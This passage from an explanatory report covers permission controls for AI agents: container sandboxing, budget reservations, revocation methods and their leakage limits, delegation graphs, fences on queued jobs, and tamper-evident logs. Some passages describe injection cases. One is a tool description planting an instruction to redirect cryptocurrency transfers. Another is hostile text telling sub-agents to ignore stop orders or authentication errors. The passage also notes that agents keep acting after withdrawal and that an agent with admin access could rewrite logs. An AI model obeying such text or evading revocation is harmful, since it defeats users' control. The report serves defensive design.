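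*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) works at the operating system level, putting each MCP tool server in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and network. A manifest file lists the kinds of access the server needs, and the user approves the details, such as one folder or one web address. In one test, a server that appears to look up places on Google Maps secretly sends its requests to another address. The container blocks these requests because the server may contact only Google's address.

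AgentBound blocked nine attacks that tried to reach files, commands or addresses outside the permitted ones. It could not stop attacks that used only permitted access. In one, the description of a harmless clock tool contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to the attacker's address, and the transfers went through a service that the agent had permission to use. The container added less than a millisecond to an average operation and roughly 150 to 400 milliseconds to server startup.

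Bühler and colleagues also had a model draft manifests for 296 popular tool servers. The reported 80.9% accuracy is based on only 17 acceptances and 4 rejections from the servers' developers, most of whom never replied. Two of the researchers wrote their own manifests for 48 servers, which matched the drafts on 96.5% of individual entries. That is encouraging, though most mismatches were permissions the model had left out, which would break a server rather than expose the user.

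These results can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems control different things and were tested differently. They could also work together. For example, AgentBound can keep a tool server from contacting an unfamiliar address, while Progent checks the payment the server makes to a familiar one.

### Two purchases at the same time

If two agents each propose a €150 ticket at the same moment, the decision component can approve both despite the €200 limit, because it checks each price against a spending total that is still zero.

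The gateway can prevent this with the single-step, or *atomic*, reservation that Zhou and Zhang recommend. If L is the limit, S the amount spent, R the amount reserved and p the new price, it may reserve p only if:

S + R + p ≤ L

In a database, one instruction can do both jobs:

```
UPDATE grants
SET reserved = reserved + 15000
WHERE id = 'grant-58'
  AND spent + reserved + 15000 <= 20000;
```

The database finishes one update to a row before it starts the next. The first purchase meets the condition, and the reserved amount becomes 15,000 cents. The second would raise it to 30,000 cents, which fails the condition, so the database changes nothing. Because no row changed, the gateway denies the call.

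The gateway must make the reservation before it contacts the railway. If the railway confirms the sale, the gateway moves the €150 from "reserved" to "spent". If the railway definitely refuses, the gateway releases the money. If no answer arrives, the money stays reserved, as in Zhu and Wang's design. The user may then have only €50 left for the rest of the day.

Operators often run several copies of a gateway so that one can fail without stopping the service. All the copies have to use the same row, because two copies with separate totals would each allow €200 and the user could lose €400. Zhou and Zhang note a similar assumption in *Bounded Agents*, which tracks budgets and bars certain combinations of actions. Its guarantee holds only if the software makes its decisions one at a time.

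### Permitted reads that add up to a disclosure

A running total works for money because everyone agrees how to add euros, but there is no agreed way to add up what information reveals. Suppose an assistant is allowed to read the user's calendar, payments and contacts. The calendar shows "appointment, 10:00" every second Thursday, the payments include €90 on the same days, and the contact list identifies the recipient as a psychiatrist. The grant allowed each read, but together they reveal that the user is in therapy.

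Even one permission can reveal information outside its scope. Sharma and Grossman describe an agent that is allowed to read this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event this week repeats weekly, the agent also learns about next week's event.

One response is to restrict particular combinations of data. The gateway records what the agent has read, and once the agent has read both the calendar and the payments, the gateway blocks outgoing messages until the user approves them. But someone has to foresee each dangerous combination, and with twenty sources of data there are 190 possible pairs and more than a million larger groups.

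The record also has to cover the whole task. If the gateway keeps a separate history for each agent, one sub-agent can read the calendar, a second can read the payments, and a third can combine their answers without triggering the rule. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing how permissions combine across agents to find such problems before the agents run. An organisation could then narrow the permissions or require approval at the risky points.

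With labels like CaMeL's, nobody has to predict the combination. A summary drawn from the calendar and the payments can carry the restrictions of both, and the gateway can refuse to send it to anyone who isn't allowed to read both. But a language model's answer may depend on everything it has read. To be safe, the software has to attach the restrictions on all of it to every answer, and before long the assistant can't send anything.

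Private information can also leak through a call that looks ordinary. For example, an agent could write "needs to be back for therapy at 10:00" in the special requests field of a booking form. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which tested checks on MCP-style systems, found that grants for individual calls can't detect sensitive content in a normal argument to a permitted destination. Stricter grants, however, can block legitimate variations in what an agent needs to send.

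For now, it is safer to give the assistant fewer sources than to hope that software will notice what it can infer from them.

### When the check itself breaks

A gateway may crash, lose contact with the decision component, or receive a call to a tool that no rule mentions. It *fails open* if it lets calls through in these cases and *fails closed* if it blocks them. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents that act between companies, requires the system to deny an action if any internal component fails. This also prevents attackers from bypassing the check by overloading it.

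Systems can fail open in less obvious ways. On web pages, AC4A hides only the elements that match an entry in its configuration, which is practical because most of a page is headings and menus. But if the calendar company redesigns its page and the entries no longer match, private events could become visible to the agent without an error message. For tool calls, Sharma and Grossman recommend the cautious choice of requiring broad permissions for any call the application hasn't described.

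Failing closed also has drawbacks. If the gateway goes down an hour before a refund deadline, the agent can't cancel the ticket. The user should always have another way to act, such as the railway's website. An operator could let the gateway continue with a stored copy of the rules during an outage, but it might then accept a permission that the user has withdrawn.

A charter should require the gateway to fail closed for anything that spends money, sends messages or deletes data. Timetable searches could reasonably continue while the gateway is down, provided they can't carry private data to an outside site.

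### Who runs the check

A gateway run by the operator can constrain the agent but not the operator, who can change the €200 in Rule 3 to €2,000, or take the railway credential from the gateway and buy a ticket directly. The gateway still blocks rule-breaking actions caused by the agent's mistakes or by planted instructions.

A check constrains an agent only if the agent can't act without passing it, so much depends on who holds the credentials. If the user's own device holds the railway credential, the operator's agent has to go through the device for every purchase. Zhu and colleagues report that MiniScope can run on an ordinary user device. Progent also lets end users route an agent's connections through a proxy without changing the agent's code, though Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy misses tools built into the agent.

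If the check runs on the user's device, the device must be on whenever the agent needs it, and someone has to keep the software and its rules up to date. The check also can't control what a hosted assistant does with data that has already reached the operator's servers.

The service is often a better guard for its own resources. The railway can refuse a purchase above a token's limit without the operator's cooperation. But the railway earns more when the user spends more, and it sees only its own sales. The user's bank has less interest in selling tickets and can apply one limit to every merchant, but it probably can't tell a train ticket from a voucher sold by the same railway.

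An independent company could run the gateway instead. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a framework also called AgentBound, though it is unrelated to the containers. It combines three judgements: whether the agent has the delegated authority, whether the action follows rules signed by the agent's owner, and what the service declares about the action's risk and reversibility. The framework applies the strictest of the three, so approval from one source can't override a refusal from another.

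If someone checks the signature, the company running the gateway can't quietly rewrite the rules. But Kaul and colleagues define the owner as the person who deploys the agent. For a commercial assistant, that could mean the operator, and the signed rules would then protect the operator's interests. To protect the user, the user's own signature would have to be one of the three requirements. Kaul and colleagues also assume that the gateway service can be trusted and that every action passes through it. An outside company running the gateway would see a great deal of the user's life.

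*Hardware attestation* could reduce how much users need to trust any of these companies. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement containing a hash of its code. The user's device could compare this hash with that of a gateway program that outside experts have reviewed. If they match, the device encrypts the railway credential so that only the isolated program can decrypt it. The operator could then run the gateway on its own servers without being able to read the credential or change the program unnoticed. Ibrahim and Li's delegations could express this requirement, since one of their example conditions makes a delegation valid only on secure hardware.

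The statement would show which program started, but not that the program is free of errors or that its inputs are true. An operator could still feed it a false price or an old running total unless the railway or the bank signed those figures. The user would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Attestation does nothing if the operator keeps a second copy of the credential outside the isolated area, so the railway has to issue the credential directly to the user's device or to the attested program.

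## Withdrawing a permission from every agent and service that holds it

Suppose the user's plans change on Wednesday, two days before the grant for the train journey runs out. A charter gives the user the right to withdraw the grant at once, but several parties already hold part of it. The assistant has a token, the payment helper has a narrower one, the gateway keeps a copy of the rules, and the railway may be holding a seat. Either all of these parties have to learn of the withdrawal, or their permissions have to expire on their own.

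If the user can withdraw a permission only in the operator's app, they depend on the operator to pass the withdrawal on. Under OAuth, the user can usually cut off access to the calendar through the calendar company, without the operator's help.

### Five ways to end a permission

The simplest method is expiry, which works even when nobody can reach the issuer. But a withdrawn token keeps working until it expires. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the usual lifetime of an OAuth access token as 15 to 60 minutes. The expiry time also isn't tied to the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can outlast its task or expire partway through, in which case someone has to approve it again without a record of what it was for.

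A service can instead check with the issuer at every call that the token is still valid, so a withdrawal takes effect at the next call. This adds a request to every action, and the service, like a gateway, has to fail open or fail closed when the issuer doesn't respond. The service can make fewer requests by reusing the last response for, say, 30 seconds, but a withdrawn token may then keep working for that long.

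The issuer can also announce the withdrawal. The Shared Signals Framework, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, defines how one company sends signed security events to another. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events such as "session revoked". The sender can push each event to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for new events at intervals. A pushed notice may arrive within seconds, and pushing uses no network traffic when there are no withdrawals. But a service that misses the notice will keep accepting the token until it expires.

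A token can also carry an operation budget, which limits the number of calls. After 50 calls, for example, the agent must get a new token from the issuer, and the issuer refuses if the user has withdrawn the grant.

Heartbeats are short signed messages that a parent agent sends to its sub-agents every few seconds. Services refuse any sub-agent that can't show a recent one, so stopping the parent also stops the sub-agents.

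### How many calls get through

Each method leaves a gap between the withdrawal and the last call that a service accepts. In the table below, v is the number of calls the agent makes per second.

| Method | Most calls after withdrawal | Example setting | At 10 calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | v × token lifetime | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| Periodic status check | v × (time between checks + network delay) | 30 seconds, negligible delay | 300 |
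| Pushed notice | v × delivery delay | 2 seconds | 20 |
| Heartbeat | v × (maximum age + sending interval + clock error) | 30 + 10 seconds, accurate clocks | 400 |
| Operation budget | calls left in the budget | 50 calls | 50 |

If a withdrawal notice takes two seconds to arrive, an agent that makes 10 calls a second can make 20 calls before it stops, fewer than a 50-call budget would allow. The two limits are equal at 25 calls a second, and above that rate the budget allows fewer calls. An agent that makes 100 calls a second could make 200 before the notice arrives, but only 50 under the budget.

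The limit for pushed notices holds only if the notice arrives. If it gets lost, the limit for expiry applies, and the number of calls rises from 20 to 3,000.

All of these limits except the one for heartbeats come from *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, March 2026). Parakhin compares tokens with the copies of data that a computer's processors keep in their own fast memory. When one processor changes the data, the other processors' copies go out of date, and chip designers have long had methods for limiting how long those copies are used. A token is likewise a copy of a permission, correct when the issuer makes it but able to go out of date later.

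Parakhin tested the formulas by simulating an agent that kept making 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time, after its permission had ended. The agent made 500 unauthorized calls with notices that took 5 ticks to arrive, 2,400 with status checks every 23 ticks, 6,000 with tokens that expired after 60 ticks, and 50 with a budget of 50 calls.

These figures follow from the formulas. Nothing in the scenario is random, so 100 calls a tick for 60 ticks always gives 6,000, and all ten runs gave identical results. The simulation shows that the program implements the rules correctly, but not how real services behave. One match between prediction and result is also less exact than Parakhin reports, because the prediction for periodic checks assumes a network delay of one tick. The scenario's stated delay is five ticks, which would raise the limit to 2,800.

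In a slower scenario, budgets had no advantage. Ten agents in a chain of delegations acted about every other tick, and the withdrawal came 20 ticks before their tokens expired. On average, 32.3 unauthorized calls got through with budgets, 29.9 with expiry and 14.9 with notices.

For a slow agent, a budget can allow more calls after a withdrawal than an expiry time does. If the agent makes one call a minute, a five-minute token allows at most five more calls, while a 50-call budget allows up to 50, spread over most of an hour. It therefore makes sense to give a token both limits and end it when it reaches either one.

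Like a spending limit, a call budget applies to each token separately, so three helpers with budgets of 50 calls each can make 150 calls in total. Something outside the agent has to count the calls, because a manipulated agent could stop counting. Smaller budgets have to be renewed more often. An agent with a budget of 50 has to contact the issuer for 2% of its calls, and reducing the budget to 10 raises that to 10%.

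Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold tokens limited only by time. Many assistants are probably slower than that. In one of Deochake's tests, five agents together made about four calls a second. At that rate, a five-minute token would allow about 1,200 calls after the user withdraws permission, which is far too many if the calls are payments.

A budget limits the number of calls but not the harm they do, and Parakhin notes that a compromised agent could save its remaining calls for the most damaging actions. Even the 20 calls that a fast notice allows are too many for payments, so the service or the gateway should check the grant's status before each payment, despite the delay. A five-minute token is fine for reading timetables.

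### Heartbeats

Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, designed heartbeats for cases where an operator shuts down a main agent but its sub-agents keep working with tokens that are still valid. A heartbeat is a statement of the current time slot, which the main agent signs and sends to its sub-agents every 10 seconds in the recommended setting. When a sub-agent contacts a service, it attaches the latest heartbeat and signs the whole request with its own key. The service checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old.

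The service needs only a clock and the main agent's public key, so it can do this without contacting the issuer. Nobody has to order the sub-agents to stop, which helps when some are unreachable or have received hostile text containing instructions to ignore such orders.

If heartbeats have a maximum age of 30 seconds, a sub-agent can continue for up to 40 seconds after the last one. The service counts whole 10-second slots, so a heartbeat from the start of one slot remains valid through the next three. If the service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the limit becomes 70 seconds. If the clock is fast, the service starts refusing legitimate requests.

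Deochake tested the design with five agents running on GPT-4o mini. After the main agent stopped, the agents made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds measured and could have continued for nearly an hour. In another test, an agent received an instruction to ignore all authentication errors. It kept trying, but the service refused all ten calls it made after the heartbeat expired.

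Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but this is one hour divided by 40 seconds. A token that expires after 40 seconds would give the same protection. The agent would need a new one every 40 seconds, but with a format such as Biscuit the main agent could issue these itself. Heartbeats are probably best understood as a convenient way to renew very short-lived permissions.

Lost messages can lock out agents that have done nothing wrong. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, and with 30% missing they refused 1.24%. These rates assume that each heartbeat is lost independently. A real outage would probably stop many heartbeats in a row, and after 40 seconds all the sub-agents would be locked out.

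The design is weaker when the user wants to stop only some of the agents. Deochake suggests that the main agent can cut off a single sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. But all of its sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded one can keep working if it gets a copy from another. The design may also be weak in larger hierarchies. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the one at the top cut off all the others within 20 seconds. However, the published procedure checks only the heartbeat of an agent's immediate parent, so it seems a hostile agent in the middle could keep sending heartbeats to its own sub-agents after the top one had stopped.

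The scheme also depends on the parent's signing key staying secret. Someone who steals the key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, so withdrawing the permission would then require notifying the services. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware.

For a charter, it matters who sends the heartbeats. If the operator's server sends them, the operator decides when the agents stop. The user's phone could send them instead, so that switching it off would end every permission in less than a minute. A flat battery would have the same effect, which is safe but inconvenient when an agent is supposed to work overnight.

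### Who should lose authority

To withdraw a permission, someone must first work out which agents should lose it. This is easy when each agent has only one parent, but harder when an agent has several. For example, a user's travel assistant and expense assistant might both use the same document helper to read the user's receipts, and that helper might use a translator.

```
              user
            /      \
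      travel        expense
     assistant     assistant
            \      /
         document helper
                |
            translator
```

The user now withdraws the travel assistant's permission to read receipts. The helper and the translator should keep theirs, because the user still allows them to read receipts for the expense assistant.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into a rule. An agent should lose its authority exactly when every path of delegation from the user to that agent used the withdrawn link. If R(G) is the set of agents that can be reached from the user in the graph G, and e is the withdrawn link, then the agents that lose authority are:

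R(G) ∖ R(G − e)

A program finds every agent and service reachable before the withdrawal, removes the link, finds those still reachable, and takes the difference. In the example, the difference contains only the travel assistant.

A common shortcut is to revoke everything below the withdrawn link. This would also stop the helper and the translator, and the expense assistant's work would fail needlessly. VERA calls this error over-revocation.

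The opposite error, under-revocation, happens when a system has records of only part of the graph. Suppose there is no expense assistant, and the translator belongs to another company. The travel company withdraws the permission from its own assistant and helper, but it has no record of the translator, which can go on reading receipts. This error is more dangerous because the user believes the access has ended.

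Two withdrawals at the same time can also go wrong. If the user withdraws permission from both the travel assistant and the expense assistant, nobody should be able to read the receipts any more. But if a program calculates each withdrawal separately, starting from the full graph, it finds each time that the helper still has a path through the other assistant. The helper and the translator then keep their access although no path is left.

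When a user withdraws several links at once, the system should remove them all before calculating which agents lose the permission. It can also process the links one at a time, as long as each calculation starts from the graph left by the previous removal. In 39,991 withdrawals of two to four links from random graphs, calculating each link's effect separately on the original graph missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Random graphs don't show how often this would happen in practice, but pressing "stop everything" withdraws several links at once, so the error could occur when the user is most worried.

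The researchers also replayed 500 recorded runs of agent workflows in LangGraph. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another valid path, VERA preserved the agent's authority, while revoking everything below the withdrawn link removed it. A method that looked only within one organisation gave the right answer in 49% of 1,960 withdrawals, and missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal affected another organisation.

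The 500 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 25 different combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times with the same result. VERA's perfect score also follows from its own definition, which supplied the correct answers. The replay does show that ordinary agent software can record enough information to apply the rule. Shared agents also seem common enough for the problem to be real. Of 47 workflow graphs from open-source LangGraph applications, 31 had a component with more than one parent, although these graphs show the order of work, which is not quite the same as delegation.

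VERA lets outsiders check the result. Each agent's operator signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, so no one can omit a surviving delegation undetected to make the agent appear to have lost its authority. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding who loses authority takes about 2 milliseconds and checking the signatures takes about half a second. A service does this once for each withdrawal, not at every call.

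The rule works only with a separate graph for each permission. If the travel assistant had also let the helper pay for things, the expense assistant's permission to read receipts would not justify letting the helper keep paying. The rule also applies only where one valid path is enough. If a company requires two managers to approve an agent, the agent should stop when either withdraws approval.

Sometimes a user wants to stop an agent rather than remove a single link. If hostile text has taken over the document helper, the user should withdraw every permission the helper has, even if the expense assistant still trusts it. VERA can also identify who is affected by that withdrawal, but it doesn't notify them.

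### When a withdrawal is complete

An app may display "permission withdrawn" at any of several moments. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, distinguish six stages, which they number C0 to C5:

- C0: the issuer records the withdrawal.
- C1: the issuer's software puts a signed notice in its sending queue.
- C2: the receiving server acknowledges the notice.
- C3: the receiving server checks the notice and stores it.
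- C4: every gateway starts blocking the permission and returns a receipt.
- C5: nothing that relies on the permission takes effect at any of the gateways during a set period.

They call a withdrawal complete only when the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has confirmed the block, and the services behind the gateways have detected no forbidden effects. The stages before that show progress but don't show that anything has stopped.

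An experiment on 16 cloud servers demonstrates the gap. Two receiving servers each passed notices on to four gateways, which controlled access to files and a database. In the faulty condition, a firewall rule cut one receiver off from its gateways. Both receivers still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the issuer saw nothing wrong. Of the 225 calls the researchers then made, 112 took effect. The number was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat on newly installed servers. No calls took effect when the connection worked.

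The experiment shows that an issuer can't tell a working withdrawal from a failed one by checking only whether the notice was delivered and stored. The 112 calls can't be used to estimate how often withdrawals fail, because the researchers fixed their share in advance by disconnecting half of the gateways and assigning 112 of the 225 calls to them.

The same fault affected agents that chose their own actions. In a second experiment, researchers gave file and database tasks to an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini and withdrew its permission after its first call. When the gateways blocked the agent, it made 31 more attempts over 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the withdrawal notice got stuck, it made 344 calls over 20 runs, and 145 of them changed something. An agent seems to keep working while it has access and to give up fairly soon once it is refused.

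Gateways cannot always recover missed notices by asking the issuer for them. In tests with Keycloak, an open-source identity server, polling delivered withdrawals. But once a receiver had acknowledged a pushed notice, Keycloak no longer listed it as pending, so polling could not retrieve it. Recovery needs either a separate list of withdrawals that gateways can read, or a sender that keeps each notice pending until the gateways confirm the block.

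Liu and colleagues compared ten methods of withdrawing permissions in a simulation with 1,000 gateways. When 20% of the gateways could not receive direct notices, only two methods met all of the researchers' requirements. In one, gateways regularly read a signed log of withdrawals, and about 51 unauthorized calls per gateway got through. The other combined direct notices with a second route through neighbouring gateways and a readable log, and about 0.9 unauthorized calls per gateway got through.

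Expiry failed because it leaves no evidence that a withdrawal happened. Checking the status at every request took 600 messages per gateway, compared with 8 for the combined method, and refused a fifth of legitimate calls if gateways blocked everything when they got no answer. The combined method also failed when half of the gateways were cut off, but only because it used 9.5 messages per gateway and the researchers had set a maximum of 8.1. Someone trying to stop a payment would be unlikely to object to that small excess. These were simplified models of the methods, so the exact figures matter less than the advantage of having a second route.

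A charter that promises "prompt" withdrawal should therefore specify which stage must be prompt. Blocking at every gateway is the earliest stage that matters much to a user. The app could show "blocked at 6 of 8 services" until all of them have confirmed, and operators can rehearse this in withdrawal drills. Even a full set of receipts covers only the gateways on the list, and an operator that runs the gateways can produce receipts for blocks it never installed. Reports from the railway or the calendar company are better evidence because those companies can see whether the agent is still acting.

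### Jobs that outlive the token

Blocking an agent's new calls doesn't cancel requests that a service has already accepted. Suppose that on Tuesday the assistant asked the railway to hold a seat and to buy the ticket automatically if the price fell below €60. On Wednesday the user withdraws the grant. The token stops working and the assistant shuts down, but the railway checked the token only on Tuesday, when it accepted the order, so it still buys the ticket when the price falls on Thursday.

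Even on the operator's own machines, a cancelled or timed-out run can still produce effects afterwards, as Khan's tests of agent frameworks showed.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that a reply such as "cancellation accepted" confirms only that one program received the request. Both MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, treat cancellation as a request to try to stop. The reply doesn't confirm the cancellation of a job that the program has already passed to someone else, a token made from the original one, or a reservation at another company.

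Their proposed procedure closes these routes in stages:

1. The issuer retires the grant, so that nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge a permission under it.
2. Each service installs a *fence*. From that moment, it rejects any action that relies on the retired grant, including jobs it accepted earlier and hasn't yet carried out.
3. Each service reports what took effect before its fence, what is still open, and which jobs it sent to other services or received from them.
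4. A checker compares the reports and makes sure that every job one service sent has arrived somewhere, expired, or met a fence.

The last step catches jobs in transit. The railway may have just sent an order that hasn't reached the payment company yet. Both companies would then correctly report that they have no open orders, but the payment would still go through.

The checker then gives one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means every service on the list has a fence and every job is accounted for, so the grant can cause no further effects there. *Not-Quiescent* means there is evidence that something is still active, such as a reservation that can turn into a purchase. *Indeterminate* means evidence is missing, for example because the railway hasn't replied. The checker never treats a missing reply as grounds for a Quiescent verdict, however long it has waited.

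The procedure adds a condition for shared agents. Suppose the document helper has a job waiting from the travel assistant when the user withdraws that assistant's permission. The helper may continue running because the expense assistant still uses it, but the waiting job was authorized under the withdrawn permission. That job may go ahead only if the expense assistant's permission covers exactly the same job and the system formally authorizes it again under that permission. Without this condition, the helper could still act on a permission the user had withdrawn.

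Zhu and Wang tested a prototype in 17 prepared cases. In two of them, a program acknowledged the cancellation, but its scheduled action still took effect. In another, the issuer had also retired the grant, but the action still took effect because the service had no fence to block it. Once the service had a fence, it refused the same action. This is a good reason to put the block where the action happens, but the tests ran on a local machine with harmless test records, and no real railway, bank or calendar company took part.

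The main obstacle may be companies that offer no way to inspect or block their queues. Even one such company leaves the verdict at Indeterminate, whatever the others do. Until more services support fences, an operator can reduce the problem by keeping scheduled jobs at its own gateway. The gateway can store "buy below €60" and check the grant again when the price falls. When the user withdraws, the app should also list any reservations and orders that it can't confirm as stopped, so that the user can cancel them with the railway.

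### Restored and replaced agents

A withdrawal must also apply to agents that aren't running when the user makes it. An operator may replace an assistant with a new version, run several copies, or restore an old version from a backup after a bad update. If the backup contains Monday's permissions, restoring it could bring back a grant that the user withdrew on Wednesday.

Restoring a backup can also reset a budget. Suppose the assistant has spent €120 of its €200 budget when the operator restores a backup that records no spending. The assistant could then spend another €200, and the user would pay €320 in total.

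Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose recording withdrawals and spending in a ledger outside the agents, where restoring an agent can't change them. Each version of an agent gets a new identity, even if its code matches an earlier version's, and a record of which version it came from. At every protected action, the system checks whether the user has withdrawn authority from any of the agent's ancestors. A sub-agent that was offline during the withdrawal or started afterwards therefore fails the check when it first attempts a protected action. A restored version needs new permission and can receive only what is left of the budget.

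The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 prepared cases. It also worked with two existing programs for self-modifying agents, though with only one modified version of each. As with fences, the protection covers only actions that pass through the check.

### What cannot be undone

Withdrawing a permission stops only actions that haven't happened yet. If the assistant bought a non-refundable ticket on Tuesday, withdrawing the grant on Wednesday doesn't recover the money. Withdrawal also doesn't undo anything a service did before it installed its fence, even if the user had already withdrawn the permission. Zhu and Wang's procedure lists these late actions in the final report, so the user can at least see them and complain.

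Undoing an action, where possible, usually takes a new action. For example, someone has to cancel a ticket to get a refund, and an agent that has lost all its permissions can't do that. The app should therefore show what is still refundable before it revokes the agent's permissions. The user can then cancel the ticket personally or leave the agent a short-lived permission to cancel only that booking.

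Information is harder to take back than money. Parakhin points out that an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after it loses access. It may have put them into a summary, a saved conversation or a message to a sub-agent. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can outlast the agent's access to its source. An operator can promise to delete these copies, and software can delete the ones it has a record of, but the user cannot verify that none are left, especially at an outside company that received them.

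## Keeping a log in which tampering shows

When a user revokes permission too late to undo an action, they need a reliable record of what happened. Logs called "immutable" are only tamper-evident, and Crosby and Wallach (2009) stress in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that such a log reveals tampering only if somebody examines it. Detecting a deletion also doesn't restore the entry, so a user who may need the record later should have a copy.

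### A chain of hashes

Suppose the gateway failed on Tuesday and the payment helper bought a ticket for €210, which is over the €200 limit. The operator's log has three entries, and each hash covers the entry's text together with the previous hash:

```
h1 = H("START" + "10:02 travel-assistant read personal calendar")
h2 = H(h1 + "10:05 payment-helper paid 210 euros for train ticket")
h3 = H(h2 + "10:06 travel-assistant sent booking to user")
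```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes. Because h3 depends on h2, and h2 on h1, the last hash depends on everything in the log.

If someone changes 210 to 190 in the second entry, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets a matching h1 but a different h2, which reveals the change. If the person also replaces h2, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because its stored hash was computed from the old h2.

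*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an open-source prototype that works this way. The prototype writes events to a text file, starts the chain from the fixed word "GENESIS", and includes a function that recalculates the hashes and reports the first mismatch. It records how an organisation trains, deploys and runs a model, and its staff's approvals. The paper gives no performance figures, but the method needs very little code.

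An operator who can replace h2 can also replace h3. Every hash then matches, and the log shows a payment of €190. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed genetic sequences, acknowledges this weakness in the system's log. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation wouldn't stop an operator who has the key.

An old copy of h3 does expose the rewrite. If the user's phone saved h3 on Tuesday evening, the operator can't produce an altered log that ends in the same hash. The phone has to store only 32 bytes, however long the log is, but it must save them before the operator changes anything.

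Deleting the newest entries is harder to notice, because the entries that remain still form a valid chain. Replaying the chain doesn't reveal these deletions, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it confirms nobody has truncated the log. When Zhou (2026) deleted the newest entries from a log in *CATP*, a logging system for coding agents, the checker accepted what was left. In another test, the log had 600 entries and an outsider held a hash from the 400th. The outsider could detect a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550, because entries after the last saved hash are unprotected.

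*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) describes an influential scheme that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published in 1999 to defend logs against intruders. The machine authenticates each entry with a new key, which it derives from the previous one, and then erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Wednesday can't forge Tuesday's entries because Tuesday's keys no longer exist. But the scheme assumes that the machine followed this procedure until the break-in. An operator who planned to cheat could keep the first key, derive the later keys from it and forge entries.

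### Proofs from a tree

Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving one entry is in a log of 80 million entries could take 800 megabytes of hashes with a hash chain, while their own design needed 3 kilobytes.

They used a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs. Suppose the travel log now has a fourth entry:

```
            root4
           /     \
        b12       b34
       /   \     /   \
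      a1   a2   a3   a4

a2    = H(0 + entry 2)
b12   = H(1 + a1 + a2)
root4 = H(1 + b12 + b34)
```

The other hashes follow the same pattern. The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log with a given root. To prove that the €210 payment is there, the operator sends the user the entry and two hashes, a1 and b34. The user calculates a2 from the entry, combines it with a1 to get b12, and combines that with b34. If the result equals root4, the entry is in the log. An entry for €190 would produce a different root, and nobody can feasibly find substitute hashes that would make it produce root4.

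Each time the log doubles, the proof grows by one hash. A tree with 13 levels of pairing holds 8,192 entries and one with 14 holds 16,384, so a log of 10,000 entries needs proofs of up to 14 hashes, or 448 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The proofs stored by Yağız and colleagues were larger, averaging 1,006 bytes at this log size, probably because their program writes the hashes as text.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log only added to an older one. Suppose the user saved root4 on Tuesday and the log has six entries by Wednesday. The new root is:

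```
root6 = H(1 + root4 + b56)
```

The operator sends b56, and the user combines it with the saved root4. If the result equals root6, the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered the payment, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to root4. Proofs between other tree sizes can need a few more hashes but also stay short.

The keeper should sign each root together with the number of entries and the time. This *signed log head* lets the user notice if the log has become shorter, and the operator can't deny having issued the head. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, brought this design into use across the internet after 2013. Several systems for agents now use it too.

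One of them is PunkGo, the prototype that Zhang built to implement the proposed right to history. It runs on the user's own computer. Agents submit their actions to a central program, which checks each one against the agent's permissions and resource budget, adds it to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. Zhang argues that the design always satisfies five conditions, called invariants:

- The log only grows.
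- Every action that passes the permission and budget checks gets an entry.
- The root always matches the log's contents.
- The program never accepts an action outside the agent's permitted targets.
- No agent's resource budget falls below zero.

The arguments are proof sketches that no computer has checked, though the program passed a test of each condition. On a desktop computer, the median delay was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, depending on the type of action. PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, and a personal assistant will rarely need more. Producing a proof from 10,000 entries took 19 milliseconds because the program loads every hash first, which also made a test with 100,000 entries impractical.

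When Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, its proof no longer matched the original root. But PunkGo has no defence against someone with administrator access, who can stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the whole tree. On a personal computer, that person is normally the owner. Users can therefore check the log to see what their agents reported, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute with a railway, which could object that the user rewrote it. An agent that gained administrator access could rewrite it too. In both cases, someone else needs to hold an earlier log head. PunkGo can export heads but doesn't publish them.

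### Different logs for different people

An operator could also keep two logs. It could show the user one with the €210 payment and show a regulator one with €190. Each log would have its own tree, valid proofs and signed heads, so neither the user nor the regulator would find anything wrong.

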